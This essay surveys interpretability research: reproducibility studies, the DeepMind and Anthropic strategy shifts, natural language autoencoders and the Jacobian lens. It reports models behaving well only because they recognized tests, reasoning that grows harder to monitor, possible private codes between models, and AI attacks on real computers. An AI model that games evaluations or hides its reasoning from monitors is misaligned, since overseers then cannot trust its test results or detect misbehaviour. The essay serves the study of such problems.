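In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (August 2026) tested how reliably AI systems run experiments by having them try to reproduce 16 existing papers. They compared their own system, also called Mechanist, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and an earlier "AI scientist", and had human experts and Claude Opus 5 score the results. The study doesn't give a failure rate for the papers, because a low score could mean that the system made a mistake, that the paper left out a detail or that the original result was false.

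The best-known older survey, Edward Raff's from 2019, covers machine learning in general. Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. When he asked authors for help, he succeeded about 85% of the time if they replied and about 4% if they didn't. Many of his failures probably came from missing information, although authors with sound results may also be more willing to answer. He chose papers that interested him, so the 63.5% isn't an estimate for the whole field.

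In another 2019 study, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products and films, all from leading conferences. With reasonable effort they could reproduce only seven, and simple older methods often beat six of those. The results in those six papers were reproducible, but they didn't show that the new methods were an advance. Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem when researchers compared them with stronger baselines.

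### Why famous reversals exaggerate the failure rate

Counting failures among well-known theories can overstate how often theories fail, because a surprising reversal attracts more attention than a routine confirmation. Suppose researchers publish 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. If a wrong claim has an 80% chance of becoming famous and a right one only a 10% chance, about 16 wrong claims and 8 right ones will become famous. Someone who counted only the famous claims would find a failure rate of 67%, more than three times the true rate of 20%.

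The count also depends on how one handles untested claims and divides up theories. Treating every untested claim as a success makes the field look better than it is. Batch normalization counts as a success if the claim is that it speeds up training, a failure if the claim is that it does so by reducing internal covariate shift, and one of each if both claims count.

A fair count would fix these choices in advance:

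1. Draw 100 claims at random from all papers on a subject at a few named conferences in one year, and write down which models and tasks each claim covers.
2. For each claim, state which results would narrow it, replace its mechanism or overturn it.
3. Follow all the claims for the same length of time, and list those that nobody tests separately.
4. Pay independent teams to test a random share of the claims that nobody else has tested.
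5. Ask judges who don't know the authors to score the outcomes, and publish how often the judges disagree.

One of Mechanist's own findings shows what the second step might involve. The system reported that in Pythia 1B, setting one attention head's output to zero cut accuracy on questions about what another person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, with almost no effect on ordinary text prediction. The organizers could decide now to narrow the claim if replacing the head's output with its output on another sentence lowers accuracy much less, or if newer families of models have no such head.

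The fourth step matters because researchers tend to test claims they already doubt or care about. Suppose they test 40 of the 100 claims on their own initiative and 20 fail. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the other 60. If independent teams test a random 20 of those 60 and three fail, the best estimate is that nine of the 60 would fail, making the overall failure rate 29%.

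It is hard to choose how long the study should run. Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron six years after *Zoom In*, so a five-year study would have recorded the old interpretation as still accepted. The organizers could publish results after two, five and ten years. Sample size matters too, because if 30% of a simple random sample of 100 claims fail, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

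### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Such a count would take years. In the meantime, the decisions of people who use these methods every day are useful evidence, though they reflect priorities as well as beliefs.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge their progress by "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to uncover it.

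Some of their reasons came from disappointing results. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how a given error affected anyone's ability to understand a model. They learned more from testing whether the autoencoders helped with detection, and those results were mostly negative. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off because the reconstructions never became exact and models compensate for parts that researchers remove. Models also increasingly work over many steps with outside tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace.

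Another reason was that models had become more interesting to study. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concluded that a partial understanding can be enough to solve an important problem.

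Anthropic had been more hopeful about full understanding. In 2025 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that interpretability might succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its main aim of understanding networks completely toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of his explanation concerned new dangers. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Investigators also need to explain incidents such as the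 attacks by AI systems on real computers.

Few of these reasons count against a theory. DeepMind's team had predicted that detectors built from dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, and that prediction failed. The persistent reconstruction errors make a complete account less likely, at least by that method, but they don't show that superposition or the explanation of any particular circuit is wrong. The attacks on real computers make monitoring more urgent whether or not the theories are right. DeepMind's team called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and did not say it should stop.

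The two decisions are also not independent. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote the critical study of sparse-autoencoder probes together. Kantamneni later helped develop Anthropic's newer tools, while Engels co-wrote DeepMind's announcement. Both laboratories face similar pressure to make powerful models safe soon.

Some researchers think the change is a mistake. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change. This is a fair warning against demanding quick results, but Newton is a selective example, since most people whose curiosity led nowhere have been forgotten. DeepMind's proposal also leaves some room for curiosity. Researchers would explore for a limited time, perhaps two weeks, and then test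 the idea. A successful prediction about a model can count as a test, and Newton's theory would have passed a similar test because its predictions were accurate.

Cammarata disagrees with the pragmatic approach for another reason. In his October essay, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. If he is right, looking directly for a concept like deception could be slower than explaining the whole network. He presents this as speculation, and nobody has yet explained a whole language model this way.

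### Turning activations into text

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide to the field, describes how researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything. Several of the many techniques they now use produce ordinary language. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its developers might, for instance, give a model secret instructions, save its activations and train the oracle to say what the instructions were. This training is limited to questions whose answers the developers already know, while an auditor wants to ask about things nobody knows.

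Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$, which the group scores as

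$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The group first trains both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

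This reward doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could develop a private code in which, for example, sentence order carries information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

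The descriptions still contain many false statements. One, for a text about Korean historical records, got the subject right but named a source the text did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved, probably because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, and a made-up detail about Korean history can still help the reconstructor approximate the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes more than details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

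A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about what a model believes in this way. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned one. The group therefore tested whether such descriptions appear when they should. They appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

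For each conversation, the group sampled 50 descriptions and flagged the conversation if any of them mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this method would flag about 39% of ordinary conversations. It actually flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. This is good evidence that the descriptions pick up something about testing, but weaker evidence that the model believed it was in a test, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and might infer something from an activation that the original model had not.

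These tools are most convincing when they lead to a discovery that researchers can check in another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept assuming the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The group therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another test, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

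The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, produces single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses one to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Single words leave less room for invented stories, but they can be ambiguous. If the lens shows "bomb" and "refuse", for example, it may be unclear whether the model is about to refuse a request or is discussing someone else's refusal. The lens can also miss effects that depend on how several activations combine, because a Jacobian is a straight-line approximation.

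### The arguments for and against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that years of work and large investments had produced little of practical use. Their examples included saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and a long study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. That study found attention heads that seemed to pick out the right letter, but the explanation was only partly correct when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels.

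Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubted that a short explanation of a large model could exist. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up about two terabytes and the text of a long book about one megabyte, so a book explaining the model would have to be about two million times smaller than the model. They compared such models to the weather and the brain, which researchers have learned a great deal about without tracing every part. They recommended working from the top down, by studying patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Hendrycks had helped develop this approach, which he and his colleagues call representation engineering.

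Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments is selective, like any list of famous failures, and it leaves out successes such as the work on modular addition. Their argument about size is better, but how much it matters depends on what the explanation is for. A meteorologist can explain why a storm formed without describing every gust, and someone investigating why Claude answered in Russian needs only the part of the explanation that concerns language. Someone trying to prove that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour can't leave out as much. The argument is strong against using interpretability to guarantee safety and much weaker against using it to investigate particular failures. The disagreement with DeepMind's team is also smaller than the essay's title suggests, because the direction that exposed Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour is an example of the top-down methods that Hendrycks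 and Hiscott prefer.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defended interpretability research against its sceptics the same year. He is well placed to judge the negative results because he helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting beat sparse autoencoders at steering. He has long argued that testing a model's behaviour can't provide guarantees, because people can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed its tests partly by recognizing that they were tests. But the argument shows only that behavioural tests aren't enough. Existing interpretability methods don't provide guarantees either, because their explanations leave out rare behaviour.

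### Studying training instead of finished models

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) argued that researchers too often treat a trained network as though someone had designed it, and look for a purpose in every part. Some parts of an animal are leftovers from its evolutionary past, and a network could likewise contain structures that helped early in training but no longer do much.

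Class-selective neurons seem to be an example. Leavitt and Morcos had found that image classifiers could do well with much less selectivity, which left open why such neurons appear. In 2023 Omkar Ranadive and colleagues followed networks through training on ImageNet and found that class-selective neurons appeared in the first few passes through the data, then became less common. Suppressing them early badly hurt the final network, while suppressing them later made little difference. The old belief that classifiers depend on these neurons was wrong about finished networks but partly right about how networks learn, which ablating a finished network could not have revealed.

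Studying training requires copies of a model saved along the way. Small open models such as Pythia and OLMo provide them, which is why Wang, Fang and colleagues used both to study when their belief heads form. Companies rarely release such copies of their strongest models, so outside researchers can usually study only the finished model, if they can access its activations at all.
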